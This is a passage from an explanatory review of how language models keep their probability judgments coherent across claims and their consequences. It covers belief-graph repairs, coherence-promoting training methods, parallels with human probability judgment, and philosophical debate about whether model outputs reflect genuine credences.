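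King and colleagues also showed the model the finished graph and asked it to rate the whole claim. On a development set, this lowered the calibration error only from 0.38 to 0.35, while multiplying its ratings of the parts lowered it to 0.10. The model's uncertainty about the parts apparently didn't carry over to its rating of the whole claim, even though the graph included those parts.

*Semantic Bayesian World Models* (Soru, September 2026) proposes attaching probabilities to the facts in online databases and requiring them to pass the static check. It reports no experiments. Suppose a vision system gives 0.9 to "this is a cup" and 0.6 to "this is a container". Soru would move these to the nearest coherent values. If "nearest" means the smallest total squared change, both become 0.75.

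Giving "cup" and "container" equal probabilities is a poor fix, as the Nvidia forecasts showed, because learning "container" would then make "cup" certain. The proposal's other half, updating probabilities by conditioning on new observations, is more promising because the system could then calculate the recovery that true-or-false labels don't show. But exact calculations become impractical for large graphs, which Soru lists as an unsolved problem.

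### Where the repairs go wrong

An invalid implication can make a belief graph reject a true claim. Entailer produced the premises "some people don't mind not moving for an hour" and "breathing is a kind of movement", and accepted that they entail "some people don't mind not breathing for an hour". If a solver keeps this rule, it must accept the absurd conclusion or reject a reasonable premise. When Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong, bad rules contributed to about 10% of the errors. Missing rules contributed to about 30%. In one case, no rule mentioned that a person has a second lung, so REFLEX concluded that a person can't survive losing one.

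Newer models still make such mistakes. King and colleagues had three language models check a sample of their graphs. On office workflows, the judges found that a claim entailed its parts in 65% to 80% of checks for graphs from GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 42% to 64% for graphs from Qwen3.8-27B. The Qwen graphs nevertheless gave better-calibrated estimates, so good calibration doesn't show that a graph's implications are correct.

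Errors can also reinforce each other. Suppose the penalty for dropping a claim is 1.0, and the model confidently but wrongly rates one of the claim's consequences as false. If the penalty for breaking the rule that links them is 0.6, the solver breaks the rule and keeps the claim. Now suppose the graph also includes a paraphrase of that consequence, which the model also rates as false. Breaking both rules carries a total penalty of 1.2, so the solver drops the claim, even though the paraphrase adds no new evidence against it.

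Something similar happened in *BeliefBank*, where the solver concluded that a rat is a cat even though Macaw had correctly answered that it isn't. Assigning "false" to everything would satisfy every rule of the form "if X is a dog, X has a tail". To discourage this, Kassner and colleagues added weaker rules in the opposite direction, such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog or a cat or…". Macaw also answered that rats have tails and catch mice, and several of these weak rules together outweighed the strong rule against a rat being a cat. Having a tail and catching mice are weak evidence that an animal is a cat, because they are common among other animals.

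Multiplying probabilities creates the same problem. If two parts of a claim each have a probability of 0.8 and mean the same thing, the probability that both are true is 0.8, but the product is 0.64. Each redundant part lowers the estimate further. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning graphs gave office workflows an average success probability of 0.15, but the agents had succeeded 39% of the time. Overlap may be one cause, since the judges found more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol's graphs than in Qwen's. A mistake about a single part can also lower the estimate. In one case, an agent entered a value that the system rejected, then corrected it and completed the task. The graph included the rejection but not the correction, so one part got a rating of 0.10 and the estimate for the whole task fell to 0.08.

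A set of beliefs can be consistent and false. Entailer was confident that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water. These false beliefs led REFLEX to overturn the model's correct belief that deltas aren't a reliable source of fresh water. *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference* (Huntsman and Thomas, 2025) gives an example with nine statements about Dutch cities, linked by how well they fit together. The best-fitting sets include the false statement "The Hague is the capital", alongside the statements that parliament is there and that the prime minister lives there. A set with the correct capital, Amsterdam, fits almost as well, and a small change to the links could make it fit best.

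Even so, the repairs did more good than harm in the tests where both were measured. In Mitchell and colleagues' three experiments, 28% to 29% of the changes that affected the score made it worse, and the rest improved it. All these repairs happen outside the model and leave its weights unchanged, so it can give the same incoherent answers when asked again.

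## Can training make models respect implications?

Training can make models respect implications, up to a point. Researchers have trained small models to follow implications about subjects that weren't in the training data. But training a model on one rule of probability often doesn't improve it on the others, and sometimes makes it worse. A model can also obey a rule in a useless way, for example by giving every statement a credence of 0.5.

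Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to "Anna has a beagle" (H) and only 0.2 to "Anna has a dog" (E). Methods for making these credences coherent differ in whether they lower the first, raise the second, or do both.

### Adjusting the answers

ArbitrageForecaster, a system built by Paleka and colleagues, changes a model's forecasts without retraining it. To answer a question, it takes four steps:

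1. It writes one or more logically related questions, such as the negation of the original.
2. It asks the base model for the probability of each, including the original.
3. It calculates the coherent prices that would earn a trader the largest guaranteed profit against those answers.
4. It returns the new price of the original question as its forecast.

The third step gives 0.38 for both the beagle and the dog. The system can apply several rules in turn. Each time, it gives the running forecast more weight, because that forecast already combines several answers.

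One round doesn't guarantee coherence, because the system writes new related questions for every question it answers. Suppose the base model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The system answers about 0.55 to the original question and 0.65 to the first paraphrase. Further rounds can narrow the gap, but four rounds with all ten rules would cost about $2,500 per question, even with the cheap GPT-4o-mini, so Paleka and colleagues adjusted for only three of the rules. The table shows how often the forecasts failed each check after four rounds with one rule.

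| Check | GPT-4o-mini alone | Adjusted for negation | Adjusted for paraphrase | Adjusted for total probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 43% | 9% | 44% | 53% |
| Paraphrase | 27% | 17% | 3% | 18% |
| Consequence | 10% | 3% | 2% | 6% |
| And | 20% | 65% | 12% | 5% |
| Conditional probability | 88% | 96% | 95% | 87% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

The Consequence check, the static check for entailment, improved in all three versions even though none of them targeted it. Averaging may explain much of this, since a forecast that combines several answers is less likely to be out of order by chance.

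The And check also partly tests entailment, because "A and B" can't be more probable than A. Failures on it more than tripled after the adjustment for negation. This can happen when, for example, a model gives 0.3 to A, 0.7 to "not A", 0.2 to "A and B", and 0.4 to "not both A and B". The first two add up to 1, so the adjustment doesn't change them. The other two add up to only 0.6, and adjusting them raises "A and B" to 0.38, which is higher than the 0.3 for A. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the adjustments don't reliably improve accuracy or results on checks they weren't designed for.

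The loss of accuracy is consistent with the argument that coherent credences can always be closer to the truth, because that argument is about the total error across a set of statements. Moving the credences in the beagle and the dog to 0.4 each lowers their total squared error whatever is true. But if Anna does have a beagle, the error on the beagle alone rises from 0.16 to 0.36. ArbitrageForecaster returns only the forecast for the original question, so the argument doesn't guarantee that this forecast will be more accurate.

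### Penalising broken rules during training

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, change the model itself. They take the probability that it answers "yes" to each statement, treat the statements as independent, and add up the probability of every combination that a rule allows. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that sum. An implication forbids only "H without E", so the loss is

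$$L = -\ln\left[1 - P(H)\,(1 - P(E))\right]$$

With a credence of 0.6 in the beagle (H) and 0.2 in the dog (E), the forbidden combination has a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the loss is −ln 0.52, or about 0.65. Training can reduce the loss by lowering H or raising E. If training could adjust the log-odds of the two statements directly, the fall in H's log-odds and the rise in E's would be in the ratio 1 − P(H) to P(E). That ratio starts at 0.4 to 0.2, so H's log-odds at first move twice as far as E's, and the two credences meet at about 0.31.

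Coherent credences can still have a positive loss, because the loss reaches zero only when H is certainly false or E is certainly true. For example, credences of 0.2 for a beagle and 0.5 for a dog are coherent but have a loss of about 0.11, because the assumption of independence gives a 10% chance to a beagle that isn't a dog. The loss therefore penalises reasonable uncertainty as well as incoherence. Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence can bias what a model learns.

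Their earlier paper, *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), points out another weakness, which is that the rule alone can't teach a model the facts. When E is true, the implication holds whether H is true or false. They therefore add known facts to the rules. If H is known to be true, only "H and E" satisfies the implication, so the loss becomes −ln[P(H)P(E)], which trains the model to give both a high probability.

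They trained the Macaw model on facts about seven subjects from BeliefBank, then tested it on 85 others. Its consistency on implications, measured as REFLEX's was, rose from 83% to 99%. Mitchell and colleagues' external solver had reached 91%. Ordinary training on labelled facts matched the special loss when both used 75% of the available facts, each reaching 98%, but with 5% of the facts the special loss reached 92% and ordinary training 82%.

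In a second experiment, Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on negation, on implications, or on both. Learning one kind of rule didn't teach the model the other. The two consistency columns show the share of cases in which the model's answers were consistent with each other.

| Training | Implications | Negation | Factual accuracy (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Negation | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
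| Implications, with known facts | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

After training on implications, the model almost always gave a statement and its negation the same answer. The simplest explanation that fits all three scores is that it ignored the word "not". A model can do that and still score almost perfectly on implications, so a test of implications needs to be paired with a test of negation.

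Training on both kinds of rule carried over to some new material. Calanzone and colleagues trained the model on the properties of six general categories, such as dogs and boats, and tested it on 432 narrower categories. Consistency on implications rose from 0.63 to 0.80. Consistency on the same rules in reverse, such as "if it isn't a mammal, it isn't a dog", fell from 0.84 to 0.59, although the two forms are logically equivalent.

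### Training on a model's own deductions

*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) presents a training method that needs no list of rules. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from it. The method starts from seed statements and prompts the model to generate statements that each seed implies or contradicts. It then chooses the most probable set of true-or-false labels consistent with all those relations, much as REFLEX does, and trains the model on the result.

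For the beagle and dog claims, "both true" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and "both false" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the method labels both false. If the seed "Anna has a beagle" came from a trusted source, the method would keep it as true and train the model to accept that she has a dog.

Akyürek and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B. With seeds that the model wrote itself, training raised its accuracy at judging factual claims from 71.7% to 83.5%. Training only on the seeds it rated as probably true raised accuracy to 80.0%, and the gap between the two results is within the variation between runs. The share of contradictory pairs in which the model accepted both statements fell from 34.4% to 20.4% with those seeds alone, and to 19.2% with implications and contradictions added. Most of the gain in coherence therefore came from training the model on its own statements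 that it rated as probably true, rather than from the deductions.

Deductions helped more when the model had to learn new facts. After ordinary training on sentences such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence", the model correctly answered only 2.2% of reversed questions, such as who Karen Lawrence's child is. Deductive closure training raised this to 48.3%. For people and their descriptions, such as Olaf Scholz and "the ninth Chancellor of Germany", it raised accuracy on reversed questions only to 11% or 16%, depending on whether the training sentences gave the name or the description first.

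These results don't show that the model learned to draw new implications on its own, because the method trains it on generated consequences that can include the reversed sentences in the test. Akyürek and colleagues say they used a general prompt because one designed for this test could have generated all the answers. They also generated only one layer of implications.

### Bets as a training signal

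A penalty based on sure-loss bets avoids the semantic loss's bias against uncertainty. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence as the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per dollar staked. With the beagle and dog credences, the bettor stakes half a dollar on each and earns at least (0.6 − 0.2) / 2, or 20 cents. The guaranteed profit is zero for coherent credences, however uncertain.

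Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using this profit as a training penalty. A standard optimisation method can calculate the profit for any group of statements whose logical relations are known, even when we don't know which statements are true. Andrews doesn't test the proposal experimentally, and warns that coherence can't be the only goal of training.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on facts and penalised incoherence both between a statement and its negation and between answers to the same question in Russian and English. In two of the first four runs, the model's accuracy on questions that needed a chain of comparisons fell to about chance. Its answers had become coherent because their probabilities either settled at 0.5 or became extreme regardless of the truth.

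A second experiment added an anchor, which penalized squared error on statements whose truth was known. The table gives averages over ten runs for each kind of training. The figures are guaranteed profits per unit staked, except in the last row.

| Test | Before training | Facts only | Facts, bets and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Same question, different format | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
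| Chains of comparisons | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |

The penalty didn't cover chains of comparisons, such as "A is larger than B, and B is larger than C, so A is larger than C", so the third row tests transfer. The model was already almost coherent on these chains and had little room to improve. More clearly, the bets prevented the damage caused by training on facts alone. The first experiment showed no transfer to "A and B" statements beyond chance variation, with a profit of 0.070 before training and 0.069 after.

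Dragonevskiy also trained a version with the anchor but no bets. It reduced the profit on negation to 0.118 but didn't reduce the profit between formats at all, so much of the improvement came from the bets. The same settings worked less well on a 7-billion-parameter model, where one run in four collapsed. Four small follow-up runs with a weaker betting penalty or a stronger anchor did not collapse.

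### Coherent but uninformative

A model that gives 0.5 to every statement passes every static check and the tests for negation and paraphrase, but its answers contain no information about Anna. They also lead to the same absurd updates as the equal credences for the cup and the container. If the model learned that Anna has a dog, it would have to become certain that she has a beagle and also certain that she has a poodle.

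More varied checks can detect this. For example, if exactly one of three candidates will win an election, their probabilities should add up to 1, but giving each candidate 0.5 makes the total 1.5. Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing the checks at random during training, or using a second system to search for checks the model will fail.

Extreme answers are harder to detect because a model can be certain of a false but consistent story without breaking any rule of probability. Dragonevskiy found that Qwen 2.5 7B gave most statements credences near 0 or 1, so its low incoherence was partly due to overconfidence. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was more confident about real things than about fictional ones, as a well-informed model should be.

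Rewarding accuracy counters both failures, because a credence of 0.5 and a confident mistake each score worse than a well-founded answer. That reward alone may sometimes improve coherence too. Andrews describes 2025 work in which Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model for accurate forecasts, and its violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks fell even though the training didn't target them. But Dragonevskiy's training on facts alone made the model less coherent, so accuracy training doesn't always help.

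### Should the claim fall or the consequence rise?

All these repairs of the beagle and dog credences would pass a static check:

| Method | Beagle, from 0.6 | Dog, from 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest total squared change | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| ArbitrageForecaster | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Semantic loss, when the two first meet | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Deductive closure training, model's own seed | False | False |
| Deductive closure training, trusted seed | True | True |

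Choosing between them requires evidence beyond the two credences. A photograph of Anna's beagle would justify raising both, while a reliable report that she has no pets would justify lowering both. Background frequencies can also settle the choice. If one dog owner in ten has a beagle, and the model knows nothing else about Anna's choice of dog, its credence that she has a beagle should be a tenth of its credence that she has a dog. Even if the model is certain she has a dog, it should therefore lower any credence in the beagle that is above 0.1.

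Without evidence about Anna, researchers could check the model's record on similar statements. If the specific claims it rates at 0.6 turn out true about 60% of the time, but the general consequences it rates at 0.2 turn out true far more often, it is probably underrating the consequences. Researchers could also train one copy of the model to lower its confidence in the claims and another to raise its confidence in the consequences, then compare the copies' accuracy on facts that neither saw in training.

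## Why would confidence fall, and what does that show about a model's beliefs?

At least six things could make a model's confidence in a claim fall after it reads a true consequence of that claim, and some involve no mistake by the model. People's judgments of probability also change when an experimenter only rewords the question, so a fall doesn't by itself prove that a model has no beliefs. Philosophers disagree about whether a fall is a sign of irrational beliefs, a sign that there is no belief, or no guide to beliefs at all.

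### Six explanations

Suppose a model's average confidence that Priya will sleep in Lyon drops from 0.40 to 0.30 when the prompt adds that she will sleep in France.

| Explanation | What would support it | Would the model be reasoning badly? |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | When testers repeat the experiment, different claims fall | No |
| Sensitivity to any added text | "Priya will read a novel tonight" has the same effect | Yes |
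| Missing the entailment | The fall disappears if both prompts state that Lyon is in France | It lacks a fact or fails to use it |
| Inferring something from the mention | The fall disappears if "France" is the answer to a yes-or-no question | Not if the inference is sensible |
| Doubting the consequence | The model is less sure of France after reading the sentence than before | Only if the doubt is unreasonable |
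| Having no single stored credence | The fall changes size or direction with the form of the question | There may be no belief to revise |

Several of these six explanations could apply at once. Separate evidence supports some of them, but no published study seems to have tested all six against one another.

Neutral text can change a model's answers. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put an irrelevant sentence in front of each question. For example, they began an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace with a remark that many tourists had visited an ancient castle. Across 16 models, answers that shifted more were more likely to be wrong. On arithmetic problems, a correct answer had about a 92% chance of scoring as more stable than an incorrect one. If sensitivity to added text explains falls in confidence, those falls should be most common on questions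 the model often gets wrong.

A missed entailment is harder to detect. A model may say that Lyon is in France when asked, but not use that fact when estimating where Priya will sleep. Stating the link deals with this, but it has to be in both prompts, because discovering an entailment can itself lower confidence in a claim.

A sensible inference from the wording, like the one the parent drew from the teacher's "some", could justify the fall. Doubt alone could explain it only if reading that Priya will sleep in France made the model less sure that she will, which would be much stranger. For a model that started with credence 0.80 in France, Jeffrey's rule gives 0.30 for Lyon only if its credence in France drops to 0.60.

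Smolin and Wilder provide evidence about the last explanation. They had two models reason five separate times about a case, such as whether a player in a party game was secretly the werewolf, and sampled several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from which piece of reasoning it had written. Two fresh conversations can therefore produce different credences from identical prompts. An update check compares fresh conversations, so a fall in confidence between two of them may reflect different reasoning rather than a response to the consequence. Averaging over many conversations reduces this problem, although the average may not match the model's credence in any one of them.

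### How people judge a whole and its parts

People also rate claims as more probable than their consequences. Under the conjunction rule, "A and B" can't be more probable than A. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people break this rule when the combination seems more typical of the situation than one of its parts does.

*Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) describes a similar error. Participants in an earlier study read that Linda was outspoken, socially conscious and single. Their judgments gave more support to "Linda is a journalist" than to "Linda is a journalist or a realtor", although every journalist fits the longer description. The error didn't appear when the question was about a randomly selected American, which suggests that participants judged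 Linda by resemblance rather than by frequency.

Psychologists have also studied "unpacking", or naming some of the cases that a description covers. For example, "Sarah hates horses or some other types of pets" means the same as "Sarah hates some types of pets". Hating horses entails hating some type of pet, so the named case is a premise for the description rather than a consequence of it. Participants don't learn whether Sarah hates horses, so they should give both wordings the same probability.

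Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, predicts that unpacking will raise the judgment or leave it alone. On this theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions rather than to events. If s(H) is the evidence that comes to mind for a description H, and s(A) the evidence for the alternative, the judged probability is

$$\frac{s(H)}{s(H) + s(A)}$$

Naming the possibilities a claim covers can bring more evidence to mind. In one experiment, people gave a higher probability to "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" than to the trial not ending in a guilty verdict, perhaps because some had forgotten about hung juries.

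Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski found that unpacking can also lower the judgment. They had 162 students read short descriptions, such as one of Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some questions named a typical case, such as hating tarantulas, and others named an atypical one, such as hating horses. Two other groups spent a minute studying a list of words that included the case, then answered a question that didn't mention it.

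| Where the example appeared | Typical example | Untypical example |
|---|---|---|
| In the question | 57.3% | 44.6% |
| In the list of words | 55.1% | 55.0% |
| Nowhere | 56.2% | 56.2% |

Only adding an atypical example to the question produced a clear change. The researchers suggest that people normally think of typical cases, and that the question made them judge an unlikely one instead. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) confirmed in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* that atypical examples can lower judgments and that typical ones make no difference.

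This makes it plausible that mentioning a consequence could lower a model's confidence without the model learning anything from it. The support is weak, though, because the word list had no effect. An update check puts the consequence near the question about the claim but not in it, so the consequence may resemble the list more than the unpacked question.

Participants may also have understood the question differently. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai asked how likely an Italian businessman was to travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city". Other participants read "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki" instead. Over four experiments with 1,115 people, participants gave higher probabilities for varied lists than for lists of similar items. The researchers point out that someone who took the first list to mean that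 the question was about Eastern Europe would be right to give a lower probability. They therefore stated the alternative, that he would travel to no European city, and in a separate experiment asked people which items belonged to the category. After a model's confidence falls, researchers could ask it a similar question to check whether it still understands the claim in the same way.

Models show only part of the human pattern. Both systems that Li and colleagues tested gave "either negative or inconclusive" a lower probability than "not affirmative", the opposite of people's response to the hung jury. In *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz identified conditions in which people's probabilities for a complete set of alternatives add up to less than 1. Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities for such a set also added up to less than 1.

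### Supposing something and learning it

If people update by conditioning, learning E should have the same effect on their credence in H as supposing E. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) tested this prediction in *Updating*.

In the first experiment, 40 students looked through decks of 20 cards, each showing an animal and a coloured square. A student then drew a card face down. Those in the learning group saw half of it, such as the dog, and estimated the chance that the square was green. The others saw nothing and estimated the chance of green "supposing" that the card showed a dog. The learners' answers differed from the true proportions by an average of 0.09, and the supposers' by 0.16. With different decks, the errors were 0.13 and 0.21.

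The third experiment was about which states Bill Clinton won in the 1992 presidential election. Learners watched the experimenter look up the result in one state, then estimated the chance of the same result in another. Supposers answered the same question without seeing a result, and a control group heard nothing about the first state.

| Group | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Learned the first result | 0.64 |
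| Supposed the first result | 0.53 |
| No information | 0.51 |

People hardly changed their answers when they supposed a result was true, but changed them a lot when they learned it was. The researchers suggest that people may find it hard to imagine how believing something would affect their other beliefs.

None of these experiments used a strict consequence, so they don't show whether people would lose confidence after learning one. But they do make the "suppose" control in an update check harder to interpret. If confidence falls only when the prompt asserts E, that may be because the model responds less to suppositions of every kind, as people apparently do, rather than because of how it treats the assertion. Testers could check this by including evidence that should change the answer a lot under either wording.

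### Incoherent answers from coherent probabilities

A model's answers might be incoherent even if the probabilities behind them were not. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, including

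$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B)$$

The sums were usually positive when they had more plus terms than minus terms, and close to zero when the two were balanced. People's answers show the same pattern.

Zhu and Griffiths explain this with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgment. Each event has an underlying probability θ, and these probabilities are coherent. The person or model behaves as if it drew N samples, each a "yes" with probability θ, and then combined them with a prior that favours neither answer. A larger β means a stronger prior. The average judgment is

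$$\frac{N\theta + \beta}{N + 2\beta}$$

This pulls answers towards 0.5. With N = 10 and β = 1, an underlying probability of 0.1 produces an average answer of 0.17, and 0.9 produces 0.83. In the sum above, the underlying probabilities cancel, but the prior adds β/(N + 2β) to each term. Two terms are added and one is subtracted, so one of these amounts remains, about 0.08.

The theory also predicts that repeated answers will vary most when their average is near 0.5, and that drawing more samples will make answers more coherent and less variable. The models' answers did vary most when their average was near 0.5, and the larger models gave more coherent and less variable answers than the smaller ones.

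For entailment, the theory predicts random errors but no systematic bias. The formula rises with θ, so if N and β stay the same, the average answer for a claim can't be higher than the average for its consequence. Individual answers can still come out in the wrong order. If the underlying probabilities are 0.3 for the claim and 0.5 for the consequence, two independent sets of ten samples will put the claim higher about 12% of the time.

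Confidence could fall systematically after a model learns a true consequence if the longer prompt leads to fewer samples. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.80 for the claim and 0.95 for the consequence. Learning the consequence should raise the claim's probability to 0.84. But if the number of samples drops from ten to four, the average answer falls from 0.75 to 0.73, because the prior has more influence and pulls answers toward 0.5. Having fewer samples would also push answers up for claims that start well below 0.5, so testers could look for falls in likely claims and excessive rises in unlikely ones. This effect couldn't explain Priya's case, where confidence moved away from 0.5.

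The evidence for this account is limited. Zhu and Griffiths note that answering 0.5 to every question would produce similar sums. A rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the samples, fits the models' answers equally well. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian Sampler because next-word prediction can be described as a kind of Bayesian inference. But that argument assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter, and they concede that this may not hold for individual words.

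Newer results are also hard to reconcile with the theory. With a neutral prior, it predicts that a model's average answers for a statement and its negation add up to exactly 1, however few samples the model draws. In Li and colleagues' tests of Qwen3.8-27B, the sums were close to 1 for stated numbers but well below 1 for token probabilities. The theory might still describe stated numbers, but it can't explain every readout without a different prior.

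### Isolated facts and connected facts

Even a model that always gives the same answer may drop it easily. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 samples, so its credence in each answer, measured by repeated sampling, was 1. When the researchers added misleading context, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. In one case, the model correctly named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, then switched to Jacob Palis after reading that other AI agents had chosen him.

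Xu and colleagues wanted to distinguish facts that a model has memorised in isolation from facts that fit with others it knows. For each of 2,000 facts, they wrote about eight related questions on average, covering prerequisites, logical implications or associated topics. To calculate their neighbour-consistency score, they multiplied the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for the related questions. If a model always gets the main question right but answers two related questions correctly 90% and 40% of the time, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

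They then took facts that each model had answered correctly every time and compared the highest-scoring 35% with the lowest-scoring 35%. The table shows the percentage fall in accuracy when other agents supplied misleading information.

| Model | Isolated facts (low scores) | Connected facts (high scores) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.8% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 22.6% | 11.3% |
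| OLMo-2-32B | 28.3% | 18.7% |

Connected facts were more stable in every model. This doesn't prove that the connections caused the stability, since a model may have seen more about those topics in training. The comparison also didn't test entailment, because many of the related facts weren't strict consequences. Still, if poorly connected knowledge causes confidence to fall after true consequences, the falls should be concentrated among low-scoring claims.

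Some of the misleading context was entirely true. If the correct answer was Newton, for example, the context might contain accurate statements about Leibniz. True sentences can therefore lead a model away from a correct answer even when they are not evidence against that answer.

Xu and colleagues also trained a model to give the same answers whatever context surrounded the question. On 100 newly taught facts, its accuracy under misleading context was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary training methods. This helps protect against distraction, but a model that ignored all context would also fail to gain confidence in a claim after seeing a true consequence of it.

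### Are incoherent models irrational?

*Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that the standards of rationality, which don't apply to a toaster, do apply to some language models, depending on how developers trained them.

Their argument starts from the idea that beliefs aim at truth. If you falsely believe you are the head chef at a French restaurant, you have made a mistake, but you can imagine being the head chef without making one. A model that has only learned to predict text aims instead to match its training data. That data is full of contradictions, so the model may match it best by being incoherent.

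Training that rewards truthful answers can change this. Hofweber and colleagues say that once a model's internal states have the function of being true, they can count as beliefs, and the accuracy argument for coherence applies to them. A model trained to be truthful would then be irrational, as a person would be, if it were more confident that an animal is a beagle than that it is a dog.

One objection is that the training rewards answers human raters think are true, along with answers that are helpful or concise. Hofweber and colleagues accept that this may not connect a model closely enough to the truth, but add that philosophers raise a similar worry about people, whose senses may show them only how things appear. The comparison helps, but it doesn't establish how much training for truthfulness is enough.

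It is also difficult to tell whether a model is being irrational or succeeding at its earlier task of predicting text. Training it on contradictory text and then rewarding it for truthfulness gives it two conflicting goals. Hofweber and colleagues propose training models from scratch on text whose coherence researchers can control. They report that in related work, a model's probabilities appeared to track how incoherent its training data was.

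Hofweber and colleagues doubt that language models are yet required to update by conditioning, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for a system that doesn't perceive the world. On this view, a model would be irrational to rate Lyon above France at any one time, but not to become less confident in Lyon after reading about France. This seems too lenient, because they accept that people get evidence by communicating with others, and a prompt can provide information in much the same way. The "suppose" version of the test avoids the issue, because it measures the model's current conditional credence.

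### Is coherence part of having beliefs?

A different view is that a badly incoherent model has no beliefs to criticise. Smolin and Wilder quote an interpretationist definition from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. On this definition, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by treating it as a rational agent that has them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a related view, dispositionalism, on which believing something means being disposed to behave and think in suitable ways.

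The case for these views is clearest in an extreme example. Suppose someone says that Anna has a beagle, but denies that she has a dog and bets against her having any pet. It is hard to say what would make it true that this person believes Anna has a beagle, since they say so but do nothing else we expect of someone who believes it. In 2023, Betz and Richardson concluded that the pre-trained models of the time weren't believers, because the models were inconsistent and had trouble with negation. They argued, however, that suitably trained models could be believers.

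People break the same rules, and those who rated Linda as more likely to be a journalist than to be a journalist or a realtor surely still had beliefs about her. Interpretationists can accommodate this because their definition of belief requires only good enough predictions. Incoherence then counts against belief in proportion to how much it worsens those predictions, and an average fall in confidence of 0.10 after a true consequence might worsen them very little.

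Smolin and Wilder's results support this answer. Weaker models often needed more confidence before acting when the prompt described the action as a bet, even though the payoffs were equivalent. These choices look contradictory when compared individually, but the choices under each description still varied systematically with a single hidden number. The models may therefore have had a degree of belief that they didn't express on a consistent scale. In the strongest models, the effect of the description largely disappeared.

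Whether disagreement between conversations is incoherent also depends on who holds the belief. Two conversations that disagree about Lyon are no more incoherent than two people who disagree if each conversation counts as a separate believer, but the disagreement does count against the underlying model's coherence if the model is the believer. Smolin and Wilder found evidence for both descriptions. Answers from one conversation helped to predict answers in another about the same case, but other answers from within the same conversation were usually better predictors.

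### Are the numbers only outputs?

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible that language models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. They argue that even if models do have credences, the usual methods may fail to measure them.

One of Keeling and Street's examples is temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's replies are. Suppose a model chooses between "yes" and "no" with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 at the standard temperature of 1. At 0.5, the probability of "yes" rises to 0.69, and at 2 it falls to 0.55. The user chooses the temperature, and adjusting it shouldn't change what the model believes. They agree that researchers can avoid this distortion by using the temperature from training and sampling from all possible words. But they say we would still need a reason to think that the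 resulting frequencies reflect credences.

They have similar doubts about the other readouts. A stated number is one random draw from the numbers the model might have written. Token probabilities measure how likely each next word is, not how likely it is that Priya is in Lyon. Probes can find information about truth inside a model, but that information needn't be a belief. If a model's desires happened to match the facts, a probe could predict the truth from its desires.

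Hofweber and colleagues try to connect words with claims by extending the yes-or-no readout to every way of agreeing or disagreeing with a claim, such as "indeed" or "never". This method gives a number for any claim, but they admit that it would fail for a model that can lie. Keeling and Street could also reply that defining a number doesn't show that it plays the role of a credence.

Evidence that the numbers predict behaviour is a better answer. Smolin and Wilder fitted their method to decisions in two fields, then used it to predict decisions in a third, which were also presented in a form not used in the fitting. The predictions were still highly accurate for the most capable models. This is hard to explain if each output is an isolated piece of text. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all of this and still deny that models have beliefs. The sceptic would then need to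 explain what a belief does that this hidden number doesn't.

### What would passing every check leave undecided?

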